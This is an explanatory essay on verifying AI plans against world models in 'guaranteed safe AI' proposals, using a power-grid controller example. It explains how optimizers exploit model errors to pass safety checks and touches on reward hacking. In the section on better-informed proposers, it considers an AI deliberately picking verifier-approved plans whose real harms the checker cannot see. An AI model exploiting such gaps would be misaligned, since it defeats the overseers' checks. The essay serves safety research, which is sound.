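# How optimizers exploit errors in the world models used to verify them

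## What does it mean to verify an AI's plans against a world model?

A world model describes part of the world and predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. Engineers have long used such models, as sets of equations or as simulators, to test aircraft and control systems before building them. In several AI safety proposals, a separate procedure checks an AI system's plan against a world model before the system may act, and blocks the plan if the model predicts an unacceptable outcome. But every world model contains errors, and an AI that searches hard for a good plan can end up with one that looks good only because of an error in the model.

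Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals "guaranteed safe AI" and gave it a common structure in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot support strong safety claims, because testers can try only some of the situations a system will meet. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) imagines a power-grid controller that engineers have tested against equipment failures in many kinds of weather. The controller fails when a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts the supply of renewable energy. A proof that covers every situation in a mathematical model of the grid would cover this combination, provided the model includes it.

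### The three parts

For example, an AI controlling a power grid decides every minute which batteries charge or discharge, which plants run and how much power each line carries.

The world model describes how the grid responds, including how power flows through the lines, how fast a gas plant starts, and how demand changes over the day. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. Dalrymple's examples are a voltage that never falls below a set level and a set number of minutes of backup power that is always in reserve. The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the controller's plan meets the specification according to the world model. Researchers at PSAL Oxford are already working toward something similar in the *ARIA SAGEflex* project, which aims to provide safety guarantees for groups of learning agents that coordinate flexible electricity use. *ARIA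 SAGEflex* says that grid operators do not adopt such agents because these guarantees are lacking.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version. A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next action, given the history of observations and past actions. A fixed plan is a simple policy that ignores what it observes. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, such as the probability that the voltage rule holds all day. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and may give its answer as a range. The controller passes if the whole range is within the permitted values, for example above 0.9999.

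### What a passed check establishes

ψ(π, m) does not include the real grid, so a pass shows only that the plan meets the specification if the grid behaves as the model describes. Supporters of the approach accept this. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, acknowledges in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach's guarantees "are about a model of the world", and that no model represents the world perfectly.

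A better proof still depends on the world model being accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from ad hoc testing to proofs short enough for people to read. They point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. This means nobody has to trust the AI that found it. But moving up this scale only removes mistakes in the checking. It doesn't correct mistakes in the world model, such as one about how transformers heat up.

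How much this matters depends on how wrong the model is and how long the plan runs. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy is proven safe in the model for n steps, then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A day on the grid has 1,440 one-minute steps, so the probability of a safe day is at least about 87% if ε is one in ten thousand, but only at least about 24% if ε is one in a thousand. The value of ε must hold for the steps that this particular plan takes, so an error rate measured on ordinary days can't be used for a plan that drives the grid into a condition it has never been in.

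Supporters add a monitor that runs after deployment. It compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup controller when they diverge. This helps only when an error shows up in the measurements early enough for the backup to recover, so it doesn't help if the first sign of the error is a blackout.

### Hand-written models, learned models and models with sets of outcomes

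People can write a world model by hand from physics and engineering knowledge, as builders of aircraft controllers and epidemiologists do. The assumptions are written down, so others can dispute them. The errors come from what the writers left out or simplified. Ammann mentions a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, so the robot's makers represented the contact with three extra springs. This approximation had no certified limit on its error, but it was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The simulator was not purely hand-written, because its makers had also fitted it to data, so the boundary of this category is blurred.

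A learned world model comes entirely from data. A neural network trains on records of situations, actions and results until it predicts the results well. Some of these models predict images, while others predict a latent state, a compact internal summary of the situation that people cannot easily inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues see learning as unavoidable for systems as complicated as an economy, but they warn that many learning methods produce confident and wrong predictions in novel situations, and they put an opaque learned simulator at the bottom of their scale of world models. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the problem is not only a shortage of data, because predicting what usually happens next is a different task from predicting what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions, as a new plan for the grid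 would.

A model can also be written more cautiously, whether by hand or with the help of learning. For example, it can allow demand at six o'clock to be anything from 35 to 48 gigawatts, instead of predicting 41, without specifying which values are likelier. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe for all of them. If the allowed set always includes what really happens, the model is a sound over-approximation. Such a model can be correct without being exact, like Ammann's example, which predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behavior in particular.

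If a world model is a sound over-approximation, the outcomes it allows always include the actual one, so a safety property that holds for every allowed outcome also holds in the world. But when the set of allowed outcomes is wide, few plans pass. Soundness is also a claim about the world, and it can be false. If demand one evening reaches 50 gigawatts, above the range the cautious model allows, then the model was wrong. Critics doubt that anyone can build sets that are both sound and narrow enough to be useful outside closed, well-understood domains.

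The main public effort to build such tools is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its May 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, describes modeling languages meant to cover deterministic, probabilistic and set-valued behavior in one framework. The programme starts with cybersecurity, where the system to be modeled is mostly software, and aims to extend to other domains, including energy systems, as the tools mature.

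### Model exploitation

To try a policy in a world model, a computer starts from some situation, lets the policy choose an action, has the model predict the next situation, and repeats. The resulting sequence of predicted steps is called a rollout. An optimizer is any process that searches among plans, designs or policies for one that scores well. It can run thousands of rollouts in the time the real grid takes for one step.

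Suppose the grid's batteries overheat when they switch rapidly between charging and discharging. No operator ever ran them that way, so the records don't show the overheating and the model omits it. In the model, the controller can switch rapidly to profit from every small movement of the price while the voltage stays where it should. An optimizer that looks for profitable schedules will therefore tend to choose rapid switching. On the real grid, the batteries overheat and shut down in the late afternoon, and the voltage drops below the limit.

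Model exploitation is choosing behavior that does well according to a model because the model is wrong about it. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned world models, describes this problem in reinforcement learning (training by reward). A policy trained inside an imperfect model can find transitions that the model misestimates and use them to earn high returns that do not carry over to the true environment.

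Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, make the idea exact by comparing rankings. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_model(π) > J_model(π′) while J_world(π′) > J_world(π).

A reversal occurs when one policy ranks above another in the world model but below it in reality. For large sets of policies, such reversals are provably essentially unavoidable. A reversal makes exploitation possible, but exploitation in the ordinary sense also requires a search that finds and uses it. With a pass-or-fail specification, the reversal that matters is a plan that passes in the model but violates the specification in the world.

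Researchers wrote about the problem before they called it "model exploitation". According to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, they were writing about "model bias" and "compounding error" by the early 2010s, and had taken both ideas from control theory, where Jeff Schneider had used the verb "exploit" in a 1996 paper. When deep learning made learned models common, researchers began to describe policies as exploiting the regions where data was scarce. "Model exploitation" became a set phrase only after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. Meanwhile, roboticists knew the same failure as the "sim-to-real gap", in which controllers that worked in simulation failed on physical machines.

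### A wrong model and a wrong specification

A plan can also pass the check and do harm even when the world model is perfectly accurate. Suppose the specification covers only voltage and backup power. On a cold evening, the controller keeps the voltage up by disconnecting a district that includes a hospital. The model predicts the disconnection correctly, but the specification permits it because the people who wrote it didn't state everything they cared about.

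In the battery case, by contrast, the specification was fine, since the operators did want to prevent a voltage drop, but the model failed to predict one. Comparing the predicted outcome with the actual one is a practical way to tell specification errors from model errors. If the outcomes match and people still object, the specification is at fault.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the exploitation of a wrong objective reward hacking, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues modeled their definition of exploitability on an earlier definition of reward hacking. An optimizer can exploit a wrong objective and a wrong world model at the same time, and a bad outcome does not by itself show which one caused it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns against blaming the predictive model for every collision, since the safety cost or the execution of the action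 may have been wrong. The discussion from here on assumes that the specification is correct and the world model is wrong.

### How an error reaches the chosen plan

The most direct route is a search inside the model. The controller's software tries out charging schedules in rollouts and keeps the best, or it trains a policy on rollouts and then runs the policy without the model. Wang and colleagues note that a policy trained this way can retain biases it learned from imagined experience. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examined planners that search learned latent models in rounds to improve their plan. It counted the problems that the final plan failed to solve but a plan from an earlier round would have solved.

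In guaranteed safe AI, the optimizer may work outside the world model, because Dalrymple and colleagues require only that the verifier approve each proposal and leave open how the AI produces it. Suppose the optimizer seeks only profit and never uses the world model. The verifier rejects every schedule that the model predicts is dangerous, but it approves rapid switching because the model misses the danger. If rapid switching also earns the most among the approved schedules, the operator will run it. An optimizer that revises its proposal after every rejection is in effect searching the model through the verifier's answers. And where the AI must supply a proof along with its plan, as in Dalrymple's account of the grid, it needs the model to write the proof, so it is barely separate from the model to begin with.

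Neither arrangement requires an AI that intends to deceive anyone. A short program could generate schedules at random, discard those that fail the check and sort the rest by predicted profit. Given enough schedules, it would also find rapid switching, even though it has no intentions and no information about real batteries.

If the proposer knows more about the real world than the verifying model contains, it can choose among the passing plans by their real consequences, which the verifier can't check. For example, an AI that has read maintenance reports from other countries might be able to predict that the batteries will overheat. An AI with harmful aims could exploit such knowledge on purpose, but one with ordinary aims might also come to do so without intending to, if training rewarded real profits and the most profitable practices happened to be ones that the model gets wrong.

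Such a gap in knowledge is likely wherever plans involve people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. A verifying model that people can audit will therefore probably contain less about people than a very capable proposer does. Wang and colleagues ask that an evaluator be sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. This is sensible protection against shared blind spots, because if the proposer and verifier learned from the same operating records, neither will contain the overheating. But independence doesn't help when the proposer has better records than the verifier.

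We can calculate how likely a blind search is to land on an error in the world model from the number of plans it compares and the size of the model's errors. For a better-informed proposer, the same calculation can be far too low, because the proposer doesn't have to find the error by chance.

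## Why does picking the best-looking plan also pick the model's errors?

Suppose that the world model of a power grid is slightly wrong about the profit of every charging schedule. It overestimates some and underestimates others, and over many schedules the errors cancel out. An operator who picks a schedule at random can expect to earn what the model predicts, but one who picks the schedule with the highest predicted profit should expect to earn less than predicted.

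Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and worked out how large it is. They were writing about decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options, such as ways to develop an oil field, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The same argument applies to an optimizer that ranks plans by their value in a world model.

### The optimizer's curse

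Write μ_i for the true value of option i and V_i for its estimate. The estimates are unbiased if each V_i would average out at μ_i over many repetitions of the analysis. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is really best. Then

V_k − μ_k ≥ V_m − μ_k ≥ V_m − μ_m.

The left-hand inequality holds because k has the highest estimate, and the right-hand one because m has the highest true value. The last term, V_m − μ_m, averages zero because m is the same option whatever the estimates are, and its estimate is unbiased. So V_k − μ_k, the disappointment with the chosen option, averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof and adds that the average is positive if there is any chance that the chosen option isn't the best one.

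Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. On average the highest estimate is 0.85, and since the chosen option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

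The model tends to overrate the chosen plan by more when there are more options, because a longer list is more likely to contain an extreme error. If the plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, it overrates the best-looking of ten plans by an average of 1.54 standard deviations. The formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give about 2.51 for 100 plans, 3.24 for 1,000 and 6.4 for ten billion. This average grows slowly and never exceeds √(2 ln n) standard deviations for n plans. If the errors aren't normally distributed and are much larger in a few places, the chosen plan can fall much further short of its predicted value.

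The expected disappointment is largest when the options have equal true values, because then even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaced earlier figures that greatly understated the disappointment.

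The curse comes from errors that differ between options, not from errors they all share. Suppose two options are equally good, and the analysis is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overrated 75% of the time, and an overrated option then wins. If the errors always go the same way, the winner is overrated only 50% of the time, and the average disappointment is zero. In a grid model, errors about how particular batteries respond to different patterns of use can vary between schedules and so add to the curse. An error about tomorrow's demand that affects every schedule equally doesn't change the ranking, although it could still make every schedule fail.

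The option with the highest estimate may still be the right one to choose even if that estimate is too optimistic, as Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*. For example, if three options are all worthless, choosing the one with the highest estimate is no worse than choosing another. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, likewise separates finding the best option from estimating what the chosen option is worth, and shows that the two aims call for different corrections.

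In safety verification, whether a plan may run depends on the model's estimate. Suppose the specification requires 30 minutes of backup power in reserve. An optimizer has 100 schedules to choose from, all of which would actually leave 28 minutes, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of two minutes. A schedule picked at random passes the check about 16% of the time. The highest predicted reserve among the 100 schedules is about 33 minutes on average, so the schedule the optimizer picks is practically certain to pass, even though every schedule violates the specification.

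A learned world model adds a complication, because its errors come from the data it was fitted to. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) studied decisions optimized against a model fitted to a sample. Such decisions typically look better on the sample than they turn out to be, a bias that the fitting and the optimization produce together. Iyengar, Lam and Wang describe the bias as closely related to overfitting, in which a model matches accidents of its training data, and derive a formula to approximate the bias and subtract it. The formula corrects for a limited sample, so it can't correct for something the sample never included, such as the overheating batteries.

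### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, a probability distribution over what the options were likely to be worth before anyone analyzed them. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives the expected true value of an option as

p + b(V_i − p), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²).

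Here p is the mean of the prior, τ is the standard deviation of the true values and s is the standard deviation of the errors. The factor b lies between 0 and 1 and pulls every estimate toward p. If the errors are small compared with the real differences between options, b is close to 1 and the estimates hardly move. If they are large, b is close to 0 and even an impressive estimate moves most of the way to p.

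Suppose an optimizer compares 100 plans whose true values have mean zero and standard deviation one, and the errors also have a standard deviation of one. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Since b is one half, the expected true value of that plan is about 1.77. The search still helps, because a plan picked at random would be worth zero on average, but half of the apparent gain is error.

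Shrunken estimates stay correct after selection because the prior and the estimates already determine the average true value of each option, and choosing an option by looking at the same estimates adds no information about it. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this and shows that choosing by the shrunken values leads to decisions that are at least as good on average.

If every estimate is equally noisy, shrinking lowers the figures but leaves their ranking unchanged. If some are noisier than others, shrinking can change the choice. A reader of Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents and the size of the possible error. One box was labeled 50, with no error. The other nine estimates could be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest was 60. Those nine boxes each held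 45 coins, so picking the one labeled 60 yielded five fewer coins than picking the one labeled 50.

Shrinkage works less well if the prior is wrong. Suppose the analyst believes that the true values of the 100 plans have a standard deviation of three, when it is really one. Then b is 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the analyst expects about 3.19 from a plan that is worth 1.77 on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people usually err in this direction because they express ignorance by choosing a wide prior, and a very wide prior hardly shrinks the estimates.

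It also fails if nobody knows how large the errors are. An analyst who has the right prior but believes the errors are half their real size will expect about 2.84 from the same plan. The analyst can't work out the size of the errors from the scores alone. A standard deviation of 1.41 among 100 estimates could come from real differences and errors with standard deviations of 1 each, or from real differences of 1.4 and errors of only 0.2. In the second case, the plan with the highest score would be worth about 3.47 on average instead of 1.77, even though the list of scores would look the same.

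Companies that run online experiments are in a better position because they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. The error in each result is therefore mostly sampling noise, and they can calculate its size from the data. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt search, measured a total improvement of 29.4% from promoting the best-scoring prompt several times in a row, but shrank the measured gains substantially because the noise was larger than the real differences between prompts. But Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates are arguably especially sensitive to the prior after selection. They let the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments to reduce this sensitivity. In a fuller version, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that their method beat existing ones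 in simulations and on real experiments at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

A world model's errors are mostly systematic rather than sampling noise. If a simulator omits overheating, a thousand runs will all contain the same mistake, and their agreement will make the error look close to zero. Measuring s for a simulator requires comparing its predictions with reality on the kinds of plans the optimizer will choose.

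An analyst can avoid needing a prior by measuring the chosen plan again. If the analyst picks a plan using one set of unbiased estimates and then values it using a second, independent set, the second estimate is unbiased for that plan because its errors didn't affect the choice. A trial on real batteries would provide such an estimate. But if the operator tests the 50 best schedules and keeps the one with the best trial, errors in the trial results do affect the choice, so the curse applies to them too.

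### When the model only says pass or fail

Choosing the most profitable plan can select for the world model's errors even when the model serves only as a filter and nobody maximizes its output. Suppose there are a million plans, of which 900,000 are safe and 100,000 are unsafe, and every unsafe plan is more profitable than every safe one. The verifier clears all the safe plans, but because of errors in the world model, it also clears one in 10,000 of the unsafe plans, or ten in total. Ranking the cleared plans by profit then puts those ten at the top.

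By ordinary standards this is an excellent filter. It blocks 99.99% of the unsafe plans, and a cleared plan chosen at random has only about a 1 in 90,000 chance of being unsafe. But an optimizer chooses the cleared plan with the highest score. The ten unsafe plans that were cleared outscore all 900,000 safe ones, so the optimizer always chooses an unsafe plan.

A tenfold better filter would clear one unsafe plan, and the optimizer would choose it. The filter has to reject every unsafe plan. If each of the 100,000 unsafe plans independently has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping through, the highest-scoring cleared plan is still unsafe about 10% of the time. The risk therefore depends on both the filter's error rate per plan and the number of unsafe plans that outscore the safe ones, and a larger search usually turns up more of them.

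The result depends on the assumption that unsafe plans score higher. If scores were unrelated to safety, the best-scoring cleared plan would be as safe as a cleared plan picked at random. The assumption is extreme, but a weaker version is common because safety rules usually forbid something that would otherwise raise a plan's score, such as rapid switching of the batteries. Both the rule and the errors in checking it matter most for plans that score higher by breaking it.

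All 900,010 cleared plans have the same verdict, so there is no estimate to shrink. Bayes' rule can still help someone who knows what scores safe plans usually get. If no safe schedule has ever earned more than £50,000 a day and a cleared schedule is projected to earn £80,000, the high score is evidence that the verifier cleared it wrongly. Someone who uses that evidence will distrust the plans that look most valuable, including any that are both safe and new.

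### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In AI safety, Goodhart's law usually refers to what happens when a system strongly optimizes a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal. The value a world model predicts for a plan is a proxy for the plan's actual value. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between proxy and goal can fail.

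In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so a plan with a very high simulated profit probably has both a high real profit and a large error in its favor. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form of Goodhart's law unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if true values and errors are both normally distributed, and the true values vary more, then the expected true value keeps rising as a fixed fraction of the score, however hard the selection. Among the very top scorers, though, the score barely helps to tell which plan is better. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if errors are occasionally enormous, a higher score can even go with a lower true value.

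Extremal Goodhart occurs when an optimizer selects plans in a region where the relationship the model relies on no longer holds. Sometimes this happens because the model was too simple. Suppose a battery switching x times an hour warms by x + 0.005x³ degrees. Engineers who have only seen one or two switches an hour will fit a straight line of about one degree per switch, which is accurate to within about 2%. At 20 switches an hour, their simulator predicts about 20 degrees of warming, but the battery actually warms by 60. In other cases, the world works differently beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A simulator built from measurements within that layer could mislead an optimizer that chooses the altitude of airborne wind turbines.

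Causal Goodhart arises when acting on the world changes a relationship that the model relied on. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, but many windmills in one area alter the wind there. If a simulator treats the wind as given, an optimizer can pack turbines closely together and still have each one's output calculated as if it received the full wind. A learned model can make a related error by mistaking a correlation for a cause. If grid operators start their backup plants mainly on days when they expect trouble, the records will show more voltage drops on days when the plants run. An optimizer searching a model trained on those records may then keep the backup plants off to prevent voltage drops. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) describes the same pattern in learned models of answer quality. Informative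 answers tend to be both long and good, so selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. This might be the AI that proposes the plans, or a company that owns power plants and is paid according to how reliable the grid simulator predicts them to be. The company can give the simulator's makers flattering maintenance records. In Manheim and Garrabrant's small model of this case, the regulator, here the verifier's operator, selects plans with high M = G + X, where G is the operator's goal and X is an error. The agent knows this and screens the plans first, choosing those with a high product of X and its own goal. Over all possible plans, this product need not be correlated with the agent's goal. But the plans that survive the operator's selection tend to have a large positive X, and among those plans a high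 product means that the agent's goal is well served.

The optimizer's curse describes only the regressional form. Its proof assumes that the estimate of every plan is unbiased, so it predicts no disappointment when there is only one plan. Causal errors can arise even with one plan. An engineer who draws a single tightly packed wind farm by hand and tests it in the simulator will overestimate its output. An adversary that knows the model's errors can also exploit them with a single proposal. The number of plans compared determines the size of the optimizer's curse, but it doesn't limit how wrong the prediction can be in either of these cases.

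Extremal errors do depend on search, since the search has to reach the unfamiliar region, but Smith and Winkler's correction does not fit them either. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule handles it. It describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate, because the behavior changes sharply as optimization gets stronger. Engineers who measured the battery simulator's error at one or two switches an hour, for example, would find about 2%. A correction based on that figure would change the predicted warming of 20 degrees by less than one degree, when the real warming is 60.

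## Why does accuracy on typical cases not protect the chosen plan?

Engineers often judge a world model by its average error on cases like those in their records. That average can be small even if the model is badly wrong about the one plan the optimizer picks.

Suppose an optimizer chooses among a million actions whose true values are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. For 999,000 of the actions, the model's error has a standard deviation of 0.1. For the other 1,000, it has a standard deviation of 10. Across all actions, the average size of the error is only about 0.09, and the estimates have a correlation of 0.95 with the true values. A team that tested the model on 100 random actions would have a 90% chance of missing all the badly modeled ones.

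Among the well-modeled actions, the highest estimate is about 4.9, and the action with that estimate has a true value of about 4.8. Among the 1,000 badly modeled actions, the highest estimate is near 33, and about 310 have higher estimates than every well-modeled action. The optimizer therefore picks the badly modeled action with the highest estimate. Its expected true value is about 0.3, so the optimizer loses almost all the value it could have gained.

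This is the optimizer's curse with errors of unequal size. Smith and Winkler's shrinkage would correct for it if the analyst knew which actions had the large errors. An analyst who knows only the errors' overall standard deviation, 0.33, would shrink the estimate of 33 to about 29.

Ordinary improvements to the model don't help much either. If the modelers halve the error on the 999,000 well-modeled actions, the average error falls from about 0.09 to about 0.05, but the optimizer still picks an action worth about 0.3. If they fix 990 of the 1,000 badly modeled actions, the optimizer picks one of the remaining ten about 98% of the time.

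### The simulation lemma

Some kinds of accuracy do protect the chosen plan. The basic theorem about this is the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its value in the world. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each action earns a reward, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead a policy's value depends on, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If no step can earn more than 1, no policy's value can exceed h.

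Suppose the model has the rewards right but some of the transitions wrong. For each state and action, compare the model's probabilities for the next state with the real ones, and measure the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. This share is called the total variation distance. Let δ be its largest value over all states and actions. The usual modern form of the lemma is then

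|J_model(π) − J_world(π)| ≤ γδh² for every policy π.

The square comes from errors compounding. A mistake can happen at any of about h steps, and it can spoil all the steps after it.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this form can be far too pessimistic. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the predicted and real distributions still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Dalrymple and colleagues' estimate of the chance that a policy proven safe stays safe for n steps has the same form. With correct rewards, the improved limit is

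B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

For an effective horizon of 100 steps and a δ of 0.01, the older formula allows an error of 99 out of a possible 100, while the improved one allows about 50.

Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches this limit, so no better limit is possible without further assumptions. Suppose the model predicts that, under some policy, the grid will stay up forever and earn 1 each minute, when there is actually a 1% chance each minute of a blackout from which the grid never recovers. At an effective horizon of 100 minutes, the model values the policy at 100, but its true value is about 50, because a 1% error per step has the same effect as discounting the future more heavily.

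The lemma also covers the policy that an optimizer picks. Let π̂ be the best policy in the model and π* the best in the real world. The model's value estimate is at most B too high for π̂ and at most B too low for π*, and its estimate for π̂ is at least as high as its estimate for π*. So in the real world, π̂ can be worse than π* by at most 2B. This holds however hard the optimizer searched, because the lemma limits the error to B for every policy.

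δ is the worst error over every state and action. If the model is completely wrong about what rapid switching does to a battery, δ is 1, even if the model is perfect about everything else. B then equals h − 1, which is nearly the whole range of possible values, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

Kearns and Singh dealt with this by applying the lemma only to "known states", where the learner has tried every action many times. The number of trials they require grows polynomially with the number of states, which computer scientists consider efficient. But a grid with 50 batteries, each at one of ten charge levels, has 10⁵⁰ states. Nobody can try every action in each of them, so an operator has to get a value for δ by some means other than testing.

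Total variation is also a harsh measure for physical quantities. If a model predicts exactly 230.1 volts and the voltage is always 230.2, the two distributions don't overlap and δ is 1. Lobel and Parr mention related bounds for systems in which similar states lead to similar outcomes. These bounds can treat a near miss as a small error, but they too need some limit on the error where nobody has tested the model.

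### Using the average error instead

An average error is much easier to measure. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what it can guarantee. They consider a learner that collects data, fits a model to them and then finds a good policy in the model. They measure policies by expected total cost, K, so lower is better. For the learned policy π̂ and any other policy π′, they prove that

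K(π̂) − K(π′) ≤ e + ½(c_π̂ + c_π′) · γCh² · ε.

The term e is how much better π′ does than π̂ within the model, and it is zero or less if the search found the model's best policy. C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost of a step. The average error ε is twice the share of probability that the model misplaces, averaged over the situations in the data.

The important terms are c_π̂ and c_π′. For each policy, c is the largest ratio, across all pairs of situation and action, of how often the policy would meet the pair in the real system to how often the pair occurs in the data. It converts the error on the data into a limit on the error along the policy's own path.

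Suppose rapid switching makes up one in 100,000 of the recorded steps, and the model is completely wrong about it and right about everything else. On the records, the model misplaces only 0.001% of the probability. If the chosen policy switches rapidly half the time, its ratio is at least 50,000, and the model is wrong on half of the policy's steps. If the records contain no rapid switching, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. In the million-action example, a random test picks each action with probability one in a million, while the optimizer always picks the same one. The ratio is therefore a million, and an average error of 0.09 doesn't guarantee a small error on the action the optimizer picks.

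Ross and Bagnell consider the ratio for π′ unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a policy that mostly visits states with little data. But they call the ratio for π̂ the major drawback of the method. Nobody knows π̂ when the data are collected, so a cautious analyst has to assume the largest ratio that any learnable policy could have.

Ross and Bagnell expect this worst case to be common in practice, because optimization tends to lead a policy into regions where the model has little data and overestimates performance. In their example, engineers fit a helicopter model to flights near an expert pilot's path, and the learned controller then enters regions where the model is inaccurate. If the data come from an existing policy, the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the one it was meant to improve. The theorem's bound is also tight, because they can construct cases in which the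 loss reaches it.

Collecting more data of the same kind removes only part of the problem. With enough samples, the fitted model approaches the best model of its type. But if no model of that type matches the real system, some error remains, and the ratio still multiplies it. For example, if engineers fit a straight line to a curved relationship, some error will remain however many ordinary days they record.

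Spreading the tests evenly over all situations and actions limits the ratio, but only to about the number of situations and actions, which is again astronomical for a grid. It also requires putting the system into any situation on demand, which nobody can do with a national grid. A simulator may allow this, but then the simulator's own accuracy has to be checked.

### Why almost any error reverses some ranking

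Both theorems bound the error in a policy's predicted value, but an error misleads an optimizer only if it changes the ranking of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore examines when a model has no reversals, which are pairs of policies where the one with the higher predicted value has the lower actual value.

The main theorem states that a reversal exists if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that around some policy the optimizer can change every action probability slightly in any direction. The theorem excludes cases where all the policies have equal value in the model or in the world, and cases where the model ranks every pair of policies exactly as the world does.

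The proof compares slopes in the model with slopes in the world. Suppose a controller can adjust the probability of discharging a battery at noon and the probability of starting a gas plant at six. In the model, a ten-point increase in the first probability adds £200 to expected profit, and a ten-point increase in the second adds £100. In the world, the same increases add £100 and £200. If the controller raises the first probability by ten points and lowers the second by ten, expected profit rises by £100 in the model and falls by £100 in the world, so the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair.

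An exchange of this kind exists unless the slopes in the model are all the same positive multiple of the slopes in the world. They can match in this way at a single point by luck. But because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, slopes that match throughout any small region match everywhere, and the two rankings are then identical. So a model that misranks even two ordinary policies must also misrank some pair within every small open region. Keeping the controller close to a trusted policy can make the reversals smaller, but it can't remove them all while every probability remains adjustable.

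The theorem implies that reversals exist among the policies that use the same rule at every step, and even among those that almost always take their most probable action. Reversals also exist among policies within any fixed margin of the best one, so restricting the search to good policies doesn't exclude them. A separate proof covers policies whose rule can change over time. The theorem also yields an earlier result by Skalse and others, who proved in 2022 that reward hacking is similarly unavoidable on large sets of policies.

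However, errors in the model and errors in the reward are not symmetrical. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse the same ranking in the true environment. The converse is false, because if the reward depends only on the action taken and the policies ignore the state, transitions don't affect how much reward the policies get. A wrong reward can then reverse their ranking, but a wrong model can't.

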